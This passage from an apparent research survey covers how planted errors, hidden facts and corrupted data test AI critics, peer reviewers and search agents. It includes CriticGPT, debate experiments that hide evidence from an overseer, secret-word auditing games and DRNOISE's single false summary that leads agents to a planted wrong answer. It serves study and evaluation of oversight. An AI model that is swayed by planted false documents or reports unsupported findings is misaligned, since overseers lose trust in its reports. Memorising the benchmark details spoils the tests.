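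The most encouraging evidence comes from answers that a first rater had called "flawless". The researchers ran CriticGPT on a large set of them, mostly from tasks that did not involve code. Where it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

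These were natural errors that an overseer had missed, the kind a critic is meant to find. But the gap between 6% and 24% doesn't cleanly measure how much critiques help, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a check without that selection. If CriticGPT mostly picked out the worse answers, a second rater might have marked more of them down even without reading the critiques. Some contractors may also have accepted a persuasive but false objection, as Saunders and colleagues had feared in their own experiment, and there was no answer key here to check against.

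The contractors' edits may also have left obvious traces, which would let a critic learn to spot tampering without understanding the code. To check this, the researchers trained detectors to tell tampered code from good code. Small models did poorly, so a crude giveaway is unlikely, and performance improved steadily with model size. A large detector might succeed by recognising either the bug or faint signs of editing, and its accuracy doesn't show which. The detectors' results were also a poor guide to what critics could find. In the tenth of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

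### The argument for tampering

McAleese and colleagues wanted a method for long, open-ended tasks in which no automatic test can decide whether an answer is right. Their argument for tampering has five premises:

1. People cannot reliably rate critiques of unaltered answers.
2. A difficult bug with a written description makes their ratings more reliable.
3. Tampering with the model's own answers keeps the code similar to what the critic will have to review, which a ready-made collection of bugs would not.
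4. A critic that learns to catch inserted bugs will also catch natural ones.
5. Raters who catch more bugs will produce better training data, and so a better model.

The agreement rates support the claims about rating, but the claim about similarity is only partly true. ChatGPT did write the code around each bug, but the researchers concede that the inserted bugs are distributed quite differently from a language model's natural errors. The code samples were also short and typically lacked the bugs spread across many lines or files that a reviewer meets in a large project.

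The results on detected bugs show that much of a critic's skill at finding inserted bugs carries over to natural ones, but not all of it does, since CriticGPT learned to ignore some types of error. A single recall figure for inserted bugs can't reveal this gap, so an experimenter needs a separate set of natural errors, sorted by type.

McAleese and colleagues did not test the last premise because they considered it too expensive to train ChatGPT on ratings made with and without critiques and compare the resulting models. They note that the premise could fail if a critic removes some human biases from the ratings but introduces consistent biases of its own, which training could then reinforce.

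### Models that do the tampering

To make planted bugs more natural, the team proposed training models to plant them. *SPC* (2025) does this for step-by-step reasoning. A "sneaky generator", trained from the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, turns a correct step into a wrong one and plays against a critic that has to judge the steps.

Reasoning can't be run like a program, so *SPC* replaces the execution check with repeated attempts. Another model continues the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. *SPC* uses the pair in the game only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step reach a correct answer and none from the altered step do. This is strong evidence that the change does harm. It also excludes wrong steps from which the model sometimes recovers, so the critic trains only on errors that consistently prevent a correct answer.

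For code, asking a model to plant bugs has worked less well than McAleese and colleagues hoped. *BugPilot* (2025) reports that the bugs an agent inserts on instruction lack variety and are typically far simpler than real ones, much as the teams behind SWE-smith and self-play SWE-RL found. Its alternative is to ask the agent to add a feature and to keep the result if existing code breaks. The resulting bugs are natural errors, and they were harder for all three models tested than the bugs inserted on instruction. Giving a model ordinary work may therefore be the best way to get realistic mistakes from it, but the tester loses control over which mistakes it makes. A failing test shows that something is wrong, but somebody still has to identify the error before it can go into an answer key.

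### Errors planted in scientific papers

Researchers have also planted errors in scientific papers, which models increasingly review. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early experiment by Liu and Shah in which language models found seven of 13 deliberate errors, each in a different computer science paper. Later studies are much larger and usually use models to plant the errors.

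Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built *FLAWS* from 623 papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. They had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list each paper's main claims and rewrite passages to undermine one claim at a time. They then applied a stricter version of OpenAI's adversarial check. They gave each altered paper to a fresh copy of the model that had altered it, told the copy that the paper contained an error, and discarded the error if the copy found it. After this and the earlier filters, only 7% of GPT 5's errors and 39% of Gemini's remained. The final test has 713 altered papers with one error each. A human check of 59 errors from each model found that 57 of GPT 5's and 53 of Gemini's were valid scientific errors.

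GPT 5 did best of the five models tested. It found 19.2% of the errors when it could name three suspicious passages and 39.1% when it could name ten. The scores are low partly because the researchers had filtered out most of the errors that were easy to find. The filter also distorts the ranking. It removed those of GPT 5's own errors that the model could recognise, so GPT 5's true lead may be larger.

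Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, instead controlled difficulty by varying the severity of the errors. They had models plant 357 errors, of four types and three levels of severity, in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. A subtle numerical error might be a number whose second decimal place differs between the abstract and the main text, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. Each altered copy contained one error of each type. The reviewers also read an unaltered copy of every paper.

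Of the twelve systems tested, the researchers' own, Skepthical, found the most errors in astrophysics (70.6%), and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found the most in machine learning (81.1%). The table shows the highest share of each type of error that any system found.

| Type of error | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented citations | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| Numbers | 91.1% | 91.1% |
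| Mathematics | 75.6% | 91.1% |
| General, such as contradictions | 82.2% | 84.4% |

Skepthical scored highest on astrophysics citations because it always retrieves and reads the cited papers. No other system exceeded 26.7% on them. In machine learning, models seem able to catch many false citations from their training alone, and reading the sources gave no clear advantage.

With the same model and tools, Claude Code found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when asked in one sentence to write a referee report, and 61.0% when given detailed instructions. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran programs to check the numbers, whereas with the short request it only read the paper and replied. A reviewer may therefore miss an error only because it wasn't asked to check thoroughly.

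Reviews of the unaltered copies showed how often the systems raised false objections. For most systems, judging models and mechanical checks classed fewer than 10% of objections as clearly false. Mathematical objections were false more often. Across the stronger systems, the rate was 30% for the astrophysics papers and 67% for the machine-learning papers. A reviewer can therefore find most planted mathematical errors and still raise many false objections to real mathematics. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in reviews of hardware designs, where language models rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs. It also found that tests with mechanical mutants failed to reveal some of the misses that did occur.

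A system's score also depends heavily on which errors the experimenter plants. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The errors in the first set were too basic, and the models found nearly all of them, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting information. In the final version, the best system found 71 errors and all systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, which a reviewer can catch only by knowing what should be there. One paper, for instance, had lost its statements about preregistration and about having reported every measure, and no system pointed out that they were missing.

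Litvak spread the errors evenly over 62 categories, with no data on how common each is in real papers. A score of 71 is too high if omissions are the most frequent problem in psychology, and too low if they are rare. The best system also made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether the comments that matched no planted error were correct.

Detection rates vary just as much by error type in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The best system found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight fields. It caught 85.2% of the flaws in experimental design and analysis but only 47.3% of small changes to formulas and numbers, which a reader can in principle spot within one equation. Some of those misses may come from errors in the answer key. The researchers checked 40 planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not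 to be errors at all. The doubtful ones were concentrated among altered numbers and empirical claims.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that even the valid errors may favour mistakes that language models detect easily, because one language model proposed them and another selected them. Recall would then be higher on these errors than on the ones that human experts care about most. OpenAI's contractors had planted bugs that were hard for a model to detect but that differed from a model's own mistakes. Using models to plant errors makes large tests easier to build, but the planter and the reviewer may miss the same things.

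## Hidden facts and corrupted data in agent environments

Unlike a reviewer who is given a whole paper or function, an agent working in a company's files or databases has to decide what to open, and it can miss something by not looking in the right place. To test how well agents search, experimenters hide facts among documents and corrupt data in databases.

### What makes a hidden fact usable

Take the earlier example, in which an experimenter asks when a supplier's goods will arrive and a single email gives the new date, 17 March. The answer shows how well the agent searches only if

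- the agent can't know the date from its training or guess it,
- the agent can reach the email by a path that the experimenter has recorded, such as searching for the supplier's name and opening the latest message, and
- no other date fits what the files contain.

If the experimenter instead asks whether the supplier has postponed the delivery, an agent that answers yes without opening any files has at least an even chance of being right. Its chance is probably better than even, because people seldom ask about deliveries that are on schedule. The experimenter can check whether a question can be guessed this way by asking it without supplying the files, as *WorkSurface-Bench* (2026) does for its questions about office documents.

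An agent with web access may also find the answer where the experimenter didn't intend it to. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran research agents on six public sets of medical questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. The agent could retrieve the answer from the web for nearly a quarter of the questions in one set. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages showing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set. In such cases, a correct answer shows only that the agent can find the answer online. *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark built on workplace documents, prevents this by confining agents to a fixed archive.

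*Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) contains facts that the agent cannot access. In one task, the documents the agent can read support going ahead with a transaction, with some caution. A memo about an uninsured liability would reverse that advice, but the agent does not have permission to read it. The benchmark tests whether the agent reports that evidence is missing, which is the right response. Counting "go ahead" as a failed search would be a mistake, because no search could have opened the memo.

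A question meant to have a single answer can accidentally have more than one, particularly when a language model writes the surrounding documents. If one of the filler emails has the same supplier promising the goods for 24 March, and neither message has a date, an agent that answers 24 March has made no mistake but gets no credit. Missing records can also leave more than one possible answer. One question in *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, is which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The answer is Brindle Components, but if the files lacked the arrival times for another certified supplier, the agent couldn't rule that supplier out. The records therefore have to be complete for every candidate, which takes much more work than planting the facts about one.

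### Facts hidden from the overseer

An experimenter can also give the agent a fact and hide it from the overseer. This imitates a situation in which an AI system knows things its overseer doesn't, and tests whether the overseer can still reach the right verdict.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues did this with science-fiction stories in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A judge who had not read the story saw a question about it and two possible answers. Two debaters who had read it each defended one answer and could quote short passages, which revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of cases when they heard from only one expert, who defended the wrong answer half the time. In 91% of debates, judges began with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer, so they were evidently not relying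 on general knowledge. These results are for human debaters. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate had no advantage over a single expert.

Hiding the story from the judge simulates an overseer's lack of expertise, but imperfectly. One well-chosen quotation can supply what the judge is missing, while a real overseer may have all the evidence and still not understand it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also hid the stories from its judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) added tasks in which the judge sees everything, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the results on such tasks as mixed.

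Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, conclude from earlier work that part of debate's benefit comes from retrieving evidence rather than better checking. In their own experiments on code and logic puzzles, they hid nothing from the judge. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on an F1 score averaged over correct and incorrect answers. It made no difference for the other two pairs. In those, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's claims without checking them. Hiding a text from the judge therefore creates a gap in knowledge that debate closes fairly easily, and success in such a test doesn't guarantee success when the overseer has trouble understanding the material.

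The judge must also not already know the hidden text. Michael and colleagues took their stories from a public-domain library and thought that GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. That does no harm when GPT-4 is a debater, because debaters are supposed to know the story, but a GPT-4 judge could already know the story that is meant to be hidden from it.

Experimenters can also hide a fact in a model through its training. For instance, they can train the model to know a secret word without revealing it, then challenge auditors to find the word. The auditors have to question the model or examine its internal workings, because they have no documents to search. The experimenter can record what went into the training, but not exactly what the model learned from it.

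### From hidden sentences to company files

In the simplest test of search, called a needle in a haystack, the tester hides one sentence in a long text and asks about it. *KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return?* (2024) traces the test to two early versions. In 2023, Mohtashami and Jaggi hid a pass key among a few lines about green grass and blue sky, repeated over and over. Greg Kamradt hid a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. According to *Nevermind* (2024), the tester puts this sentence into essays by Paul Graham, asks what the best thing to do in San Francisco is, and repeats the test with the sentence at different depths and in texts of different lengths.

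Kamradt's sentence is a weak hidden fact by the standards above. A model might well suggest Dolores Park from its training data about the city alone. The question also repeats most of the sentence, so a model can find it by matching words, and the sentence is out of place among the essays. In another test of this kind, a model's response said that the hidden sentence looked inserted. A random code at least prevents guessing. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) hides a passphrase of five random letters and digits, with at least 60 million possibilities, in old books. But the question still asks for "the secret passphrase".

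People at work seldom know the wording of the fact they need. *DRBench* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow and several Canadian universities, tests agents on broad questions about invented companies, such as how a grocery chain called Lee's Market can use a food-safety regulation to win its customers' trust. Language models proposed the companies, questions and findings, and people reviewed them. To hide a finding, a model outlines a file such as a slide deck or chat log, inserts the finding in a suitable place and fills the rest with realistic but irrelevant material. It uses the same method to hide distractors, which are plausible statements about the company that have no bearing on the question. The 100 tasks contain 1,093 findings in all.

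A judging model compares the agent's report with the list of findings. It reads at most five more points than the list has findings, so that an agent can't score well by copying whole files. The agent must also give each finding's context. According to the files, 85% of Lee's Market's transactions were linked to loyalty accounts as of the second quarter of 2024, and a report that gave the percentage without the date got no credit.

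OpenAI's Deep Research, running on GPT-5 and given the files directly, did best in these tests. It recalled 42% of the findings and avoided 97% of the distractors. An agent built by the benchmark's designers, also running on GPT-5, recalled 39% when given the files and 37% when it had to fetch them from the company's email, chat and storage. A GPT-4.1 agent that could only click through a web browser recalled 1%. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier.

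An agent can avoid most distractors just by reporting little. The designers' agent, when it ran on the older GPT-4o, avoided 96% of them but recalled only 13% of the findings. If a finding is missing from the report, the agent may never have opened the file, or it may have read the finding and judged it unimportant. Broad questions like these test both search and judgement, and the recall score can't separate the two.

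### One false document

The questions in *DRNOISE* are narrower, with one correct answer each, so there is less room for judgement. No document states the answer, so the agent has to work it out from records such as ledgers, rosters and shipping logs. Each task has two sets of records that lead to the answer. The designers run every task twice. In the second run they add one document, an ordinary-looking summary that states a wrong answer. In the supplier task, this document is a trade-publication review that names Orison Fabrication instead of the correct answer, Brindle Components.

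That one document reduced accuracy from 96% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 82% to 16% for GPT-5.4 and from 89% to 1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. On questions that the four stronger models had previously answered correctly, they switched to exactly the planted wrong answer 73% to 98% of the time, so the drop was not simply due to confusion.

GPT-5.4 could do the reasoning, since it answered all 100 questions correctly when the designers gave it all the records, and 91 when they added the false summary. When it had to search for the records itself, it averaged 7.1 searches without the false summary and 4.5 with it. A general instruction to verify its evidence raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28, and instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to as many as 67. As with the reviewers of scientific papers, an agent's misses may partly reflect its instructions.

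Under the rule He et al. use for falsified tool reports, we can say that an agent believed the summary despite the evidence against it only if that evidence had appeared in the run before the agent first used the false statement. *DRNOISE* examines three failed runs closely. In one, the agent stopped before it had seen enough to settle the question. In the other two, it gave the wrong answer after records refuting that answer had appeared. Three hand-picked runs can't show how common each failure is.

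An agent can also answer correctly without retrieving all the evidence. In one set of runs without false summaries, GPT-5.4 answered 81 of the 100 questions correctly but retrieved either of the two recorded sets of evidence in full for only 45. At least 36 of its correct answers therefore came without a complete set. The agent may have combined parts of both sets or jumped to a conclusion that happened to be right. A correct answer is a *grounded finding* if the agent reached it through the evidence that supports it, and a lucky guess otherwise. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a record of what the agent inspected.

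### Scoring the answer and the evidence separately

Databases make such records easier to keep because software computes most tables from other tables. An experimenter who corrupts one table can work out which others will go wrong and through which steps.

*DataTrace*, a 2027 conference paper by Kwok, Lin and Luo, uses this to score an agent's answer and its evidence separately. They assembled 83 runnable data environments from existing benchmarks, open-source projects, reported incidents and their own pipelines, which are chains of programs that turn raw records into tables and reports. For each environment, software draws a graph of which tables, columns, tests and other objects depend on which others.

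The experimenters then proceed as follows:

1. A program injects one of 21 kinds of fault into a working pipeline. It might duplicate some records, rename a column or join two tables on the wrong key.
2. The program reruns the pipeline and records the symptom, such as an error message or a wrong total.
3. The place of injection goes into the answer key as the *root cause*. The graph supplies the *evidence path*, the objects that connect the cause with the symptom.
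4. An agent receives only the symptom. It investigates with tools for sampling rows, running queries, reading logs and tracing dependencies, and then names the object it blames.
5. The scoring program checks the answer and calculates the agent's evidence recall, the share of the objects on the recorded path that the agent inspected.

A correct answer counts as grounded if evidence recall is at least one half. Otherwise it counts as a lucky guess.

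In the worked example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when the true figure is $127 million. No test fails and no error appears. An off-by-one date filter in the exchange-rate table causes the pipeline to convert each payment at the previous day's rate. The wrong amounts pass from the payments table to the revenue table and then to the dashboard. The recorded evidence path consists of the exchange-rate, payments and revenue tables.

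Two agents correctly blame the exchange-rate table. The first inspected the rates and the payments and traced the dependencies between the tables, so its evidence recall is 3/3. The second read only the dashboard figure and the log of the last build before guessing. It gets credit for one of the three pieces of evidence, so its recall is 1/3 and its answer counts as a lucky guess. A test that scored only the answer would rate the agents equally, but a company would be unwise to trust the second agent to diagnose its next fault.

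### How often agents were right without the evidence

For the main comparison, Kwok and colleagues ran each model twice on each task in a fixed set of 64. The tasks cover 13 of the environments and nine of the 21 kinds of fault.

| Model | Correct | Correct and grounded | Share of correct answers that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 58.6% | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
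| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 52.3% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2% | 39.8% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 34.4% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.4% | 16.0% |

On average, the models found the root cause 48% of the time, and 18% of their correct answers were unsupported. More capable models found the cause more often, but the share of unsupported answers showed no clear trend. Kwok and colleagues note that two other benchmarks, OpenRCA 2.0 for cloud services and AgentLens for coding agents, have reported the same kind of unsupported success.

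All 75 lucky guesses, however, concerned faults that caused an error or a failed test. When a fault silently changed a figure, as the exchange-rate fault in the worked example does, all 105 correct answers were grounded. Error messages seem to explain much of this difference. After someone renames a column, for instance, the pipeline stops with a message that names the missing column, and an agent can go straight from the message to the answer. In a small control experiment with GPT-5 mini, the researchers withheld the logs and described the symptom only in general terms. Lucky guesses fell from 15% of runs to none, but accuracy also fell from 35% to 10%.

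"Lucky guess" is therefore a harsh name for some of these answers, since an engineer who acted on an error message would be using evidence. The score shows that the agent didn't check the message against the tables, which matters most when a message is misleading.

The set-up may also have made the tasks easier than ordinary work. The instructions told agents that someone had planted a fault and listed the possible kinds. The benchmark can add decoys, such as a bug report that points to the wrong query, but the scored runs contained none, so a plausible first guess was more likely to be right.

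### Other routes to the right answer

An agent can reach the root cause by a sound route that the experimenter didn't record. Kwok and colleagues checked their 64 tasks for this problem and found that 22 had more than one shortest route between symptom and cause. In seven tasks, or 11%, an agent could follow a shortest route and still cover less than half of the recorded path, so the scoring rule would count its well-supported answer as a lucky guess. Four of these seven tasks have only one shortest route, but the recorded path is longer because it combines evidence from several symptoms.

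This is a count of tasks in which the scoring could go wrong, and nobody has counted the runs in which it did. The count also leaves out longer routes that an engineer might consider good. The 18% figure may therefore be too high, but it may also be too low, because an agent that opens almost everything will cover the recorded path without having followed it.

Even an agent that inspects the right table may not use what it finds there. In a pilot with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the researchers blanked out each object on the recorded path when the agent opened it. Of 17 answers that had been correct and grounded in the normal runs, only two changed. The agents may have found the same information elsewhere or answered without it. Evidence recall measures what an agent looked at, which is necessary for a grounded finding but doesn't prove that the agent's conclusion depended on that evidence.

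The measure can still be used to improve an agent. Kwok and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct answers and evidence recall. On held-out tasks, the share of its correct answers that were grounded rose from 83.7% to 94.6%, and its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%. When they instead trained the same model to imitate good investigations, its accuracy fell to 17.1%, and more than half of its correct answers were unsupported.

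### Planted faults and real incidents

Corrupting a finished database can leave it unnaturally tidy. In *SynthCorp*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues at Google (2026) object that this method damages tables in isolation, with no business context to explain the damage. A real coffee shop that starts recording customers' milk choices on its third day ends up with an old copy of the sales table, blank entries for the first two days and a memo about the new menu. The researchers simulate such events one after another and log every change. The agents never see the log, which serves as the answer key. The first version has seven collections of company data and 256 tasks. Letting a model retrieve a single document raised its accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points, since many of the rules it needed were only in the documents.

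Kwok and colleagues compared their planted faults with real incidents. For the real incidents, they took faulty queries that database users had reported and put each one into an otherwise sound pipeline, so only the errors were natural. For example, one user wanted cards that met three of four criteria, but the query required all four. The first comparison used ten incidents and three older OpenAI models, and a later one used up to 40 incidents and three newer models. The table shows how often each model found the root cause.

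| Model | Planted faults | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| *First comparison* | | |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| *Later comparison* | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0% |

In the first comparison, the real and planted faults had no types in common. Nearly all the real incidents were queries that ran without error but answered the wrong question, while the planted faults were mostly structural, such as duplicate records and wrong joins. The models still ranked in the same order on both, and again in the later comparison. This is weak support for using planted faults to rank models, because three models will fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and these differ so much in strength that almost any reasonable test might rank them alike. Kwok and colleagues say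 that the sample is too small to support a general claim.

Accuracy on planted faults did not match accuracy on real incidents. DeepSeek V4 Flash found 41% of the planted faults but only two of 40 real ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on the real incidents than expected from its score on planted faults.

The agents also investigated planted faults and real incidents differently. With planted faults, the three older models opened the users' incident reports in at most 3.5% of runs, even though the reports often pointed towards the problem. With real incidents, they opened the reports every time, because they could learn what the query was supposed to do only from the report. GPT-5 inspected every object on the recorded path in all of its runs on the ten real incidents, but still blamed the wrong object in 30% of them.

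## Counting finds, misses and false alarms

A test with an answer key shows how many planted errors the reviewer found, how many it missed, and how many of its reports match nothing in the key. An engineer deciding whether to release a program wants to know how many natural errors are still in it. Estimating this from the test's counts requires assumptions, and different assumptions can change the estimate severalfold.

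### Estimating how many errors remain

The usual method is Harlan Mills's formula of 1972. Suppose an experimenter plants *S* errors in a program, and a reviewer finds *s* of them along with *n* natural errors. If the reviewer is as likely to find a natural error as a planted one, it has found about the same share of each. Writing *N* for the unknown number of natural errors,

*n*/*N* ≈ *s*/*S*, and so *N* ≈ *nS*/*s*.

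*Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) also calls this the labelled-fish problem. A biologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of the marked fish turns up in a later catch.

Say the experimenter plants 20 errors, and the reviewer finds 15 of them and 30 natural ones. The reviewer found 75% of the planted errors, so the 30 natural ones should be about 75% of all natural errors. That gives an estimate of 30 × 20/15 = 40 natural errors, of which the reviewer missed about 10.

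Now suppose natural errors are only half as easy to find. The reviewer still finds 75% of the planted errors but only 37.5% of the natural ones, so there are 30/0.375 = 80 natural errors in total, and 50 are still unfound. The counts are the same in both cases, so the experimenter can't use them to tell which case is true. In general, if the chance of finding a natural error is *r* times the chance of finding a planted one, the total is about *nS*/(*rs*). Mills's formula sets *r* to 1. To measure *r*, the experimenter needs a collection of natural errors whose number is already known, and people plant errors mostly because they don't have such a collection.

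Textbook exercises tend to assume that seeded and actual faults are equally easy to find. In an example from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers have found 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 actual ones, which gives an estimate of 300 actual faults, with 81 still hidden. The notes do state the condition that seeded faults represent actual ones. Planting errors at random is supposed to achieve this, but it only randomizes their positions. A thousand flipped comparisons placed at random are still all the same kind of error. According to *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements*, the model's practical use is to monitor the experts who test code for security, which is closer to Weinberg's original purpose and doesn't require an estimate of the natural errors.

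The estimate is also subject to chance. Finding 15 of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate from about 51% to 91% (a 95% confidence interval). Even if natural errors are exactly as easy to find as planted ones, the program could have had anywhere from 33 to 59 of them. The 30 natural errors must also be genuine. If ten are false alarms, the estimate for the whole program should be 27, not 40.

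The same arithmetic works without planting anything. Two people search the program separately, and the first person's finds take the place of the planted errors. If the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 30, including 12 of the first person's 20, the estimated total is 30 × 20/12 = 50. All the errors are natural, but both people will tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

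### When errors are rare

An experimenter who wants to measure recall cheaply puts errors in many of the items, often in half of them. Errors are usually much rarer in ordinary work, and this changes how far an engineer can trust a report. Take a reviewer with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, and give it 1,000 functions:

| | Half are faulty | 2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty functions | 500 | 20 |
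| Faulty functions it reports | 450 | 18 |
| Sound functions | 500 | 980 |
| Sound functions it reports | 50 | 98 |
| Share of its reports that are true | 90% | 16% |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns. In the second, it simply has far more sound functions to be wrong about. If *p* is the share of items that are faulty, *R* the recall and *F* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

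The reviewer would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2%, one fiftieth of its current rate, for 90% of its reports to be true when only 2% of the functions are faulty.

This affects reviewers most when they seldom miss a bug but often reject sound work, like the ones in *RTLReviewBench*. At the rates of Dong's auditor after the rewording, two thirds of its objections would be to defective code if half the code were defective, but only 4% would be if 2% of the code were defective. A precision figure from a planted test therefore means little unless the experimenter also gives the share of faulty items, and anyone using the reviewer would need to recalculate precision for the share they expect in their own work.

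### People searching for rare targets

The calculation above treats recall as fixed, but people miss more when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this, by Wolfe and colleagues. When they reduced the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%. A test in which half of the items contain planted errors may therefore overstate how well a human reviewer catches errors in ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

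People might miss rare targets more often because they get worse at telling targets from harmless items, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each comparison, people searched once with targets in 1% to 30% of trials and once with targets in about half. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report them, by about 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because smaller studies reported larger effects. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

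A more reluctant searcher also raises fewer false alarms, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that both hits and false alarms fall when targets are rare. So for a human reviewer, the 16% in the table is probably too pessimistic, and the 90% recall used to calculate it is probably too high.

Airports project fictional threats into scans of bags, and Buser and colleagues found these to be a useful measure of screeners. The fictional threats may also help screeners find real ones, because they make targets less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether inserted targets improve the search for real ones. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. In one condition, the researchers added displays with known targets and told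 the students after each one where the target was. The students then found more of the ordinary Ts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

The second experiment is more worrying for anyone who plants errors. Students searched for either a T or an O. When every inserted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers inserted most often, but they did not inspect more items when there were inserted targets.

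If code reviewers behave the same way, a team that plants only off-by-one errors will get reviewers who are good at finding off-by-one errors, and their scores will rise even though their recall for other errors may not. This inference is tentative because it comes from students looking at letters, but planting several kinds of error is a precaution that takes little effort.

Evidence that inserted targets help in practice is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve the search for rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each case.

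A model that reviews each function in a fresh session can't learn from earlier functions that errors are rare, so it has no obvious reason to grow reluctant to report them, as people do. But its instructions can also shape what it expects. Telling a model that somebody has planted a fault, as Kwok and colleagues did, gives it a reason to keep looking that it won't have in real work.

### How little a perfect score proves

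If a reviewer's true miss rate is *m* and the trials are independent, the chance that it finds all 60 planted errors in a test is (1 − *m*)^60. A reviewer that misses 1% of errors will get a perfect score 55% of the time. The chance falls to 5% when *m* is 4.9%, so a perfect score rules out only miss rates above about 5%, with 95% confidence.

If a reviewer catches all *k* planted errors, the test rules out miss rates above roughly 3/*k*. Showing that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of errors therefore takes about 300 planted errors with no misses, and showing fewer than one in a thousand takes about 3,000. With 60 planted errors, a single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 4.9% to 7.7%. Very small tests prove little, because a reviewer that catches seven errors out of ten could have a true recall anywhere from 35% to 93%.

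Planted errors are often not independent, because it is easy to make many from one pattern. Suppose the 60 errors are five kinds with twelve copies of each, and a reviewer either always catches a kind or never does. The test then has five independent trials, and a perfect score would be compatible with the reviewer missing up to 45% of the kinds of error the experimenter could have chosen. Running the reviewer again on the same items shows how consistent the reviewer is, but adds no new errors.

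The same limits apply to false alarms, where they matter more. A reviewer that raises no false alarms on 60 sound functions may still have a false alarm rate of 4.9%. At that rate, if 2% of functions are faulty and the reviewer catches 90% of them, as few as 27% of its reports would be true. To show that at least 90% would be true, the experimenter would need about 1,500 sound functions and no false alarms. A test meant to predict precision on ordinary code therefore needs many more sound items than faulty ones.

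### Real bugs missing from the answer key

If the reviewer that found 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 natural ones also filed 15 false reports, it filed 60 in all. An experimenter who scores only against the key will count 45 false alarms and calculate a precision of 25%, whereas one who checks each report will calculate 75%. This underestimate is largest for the reviewers that find the most natural errors. Giving credit for every report that matches no planted error would be no better, because models also invent bugs, as CriticGPT did. If there are too many reports to check, the experimenter can check a random sample and scale up the result.

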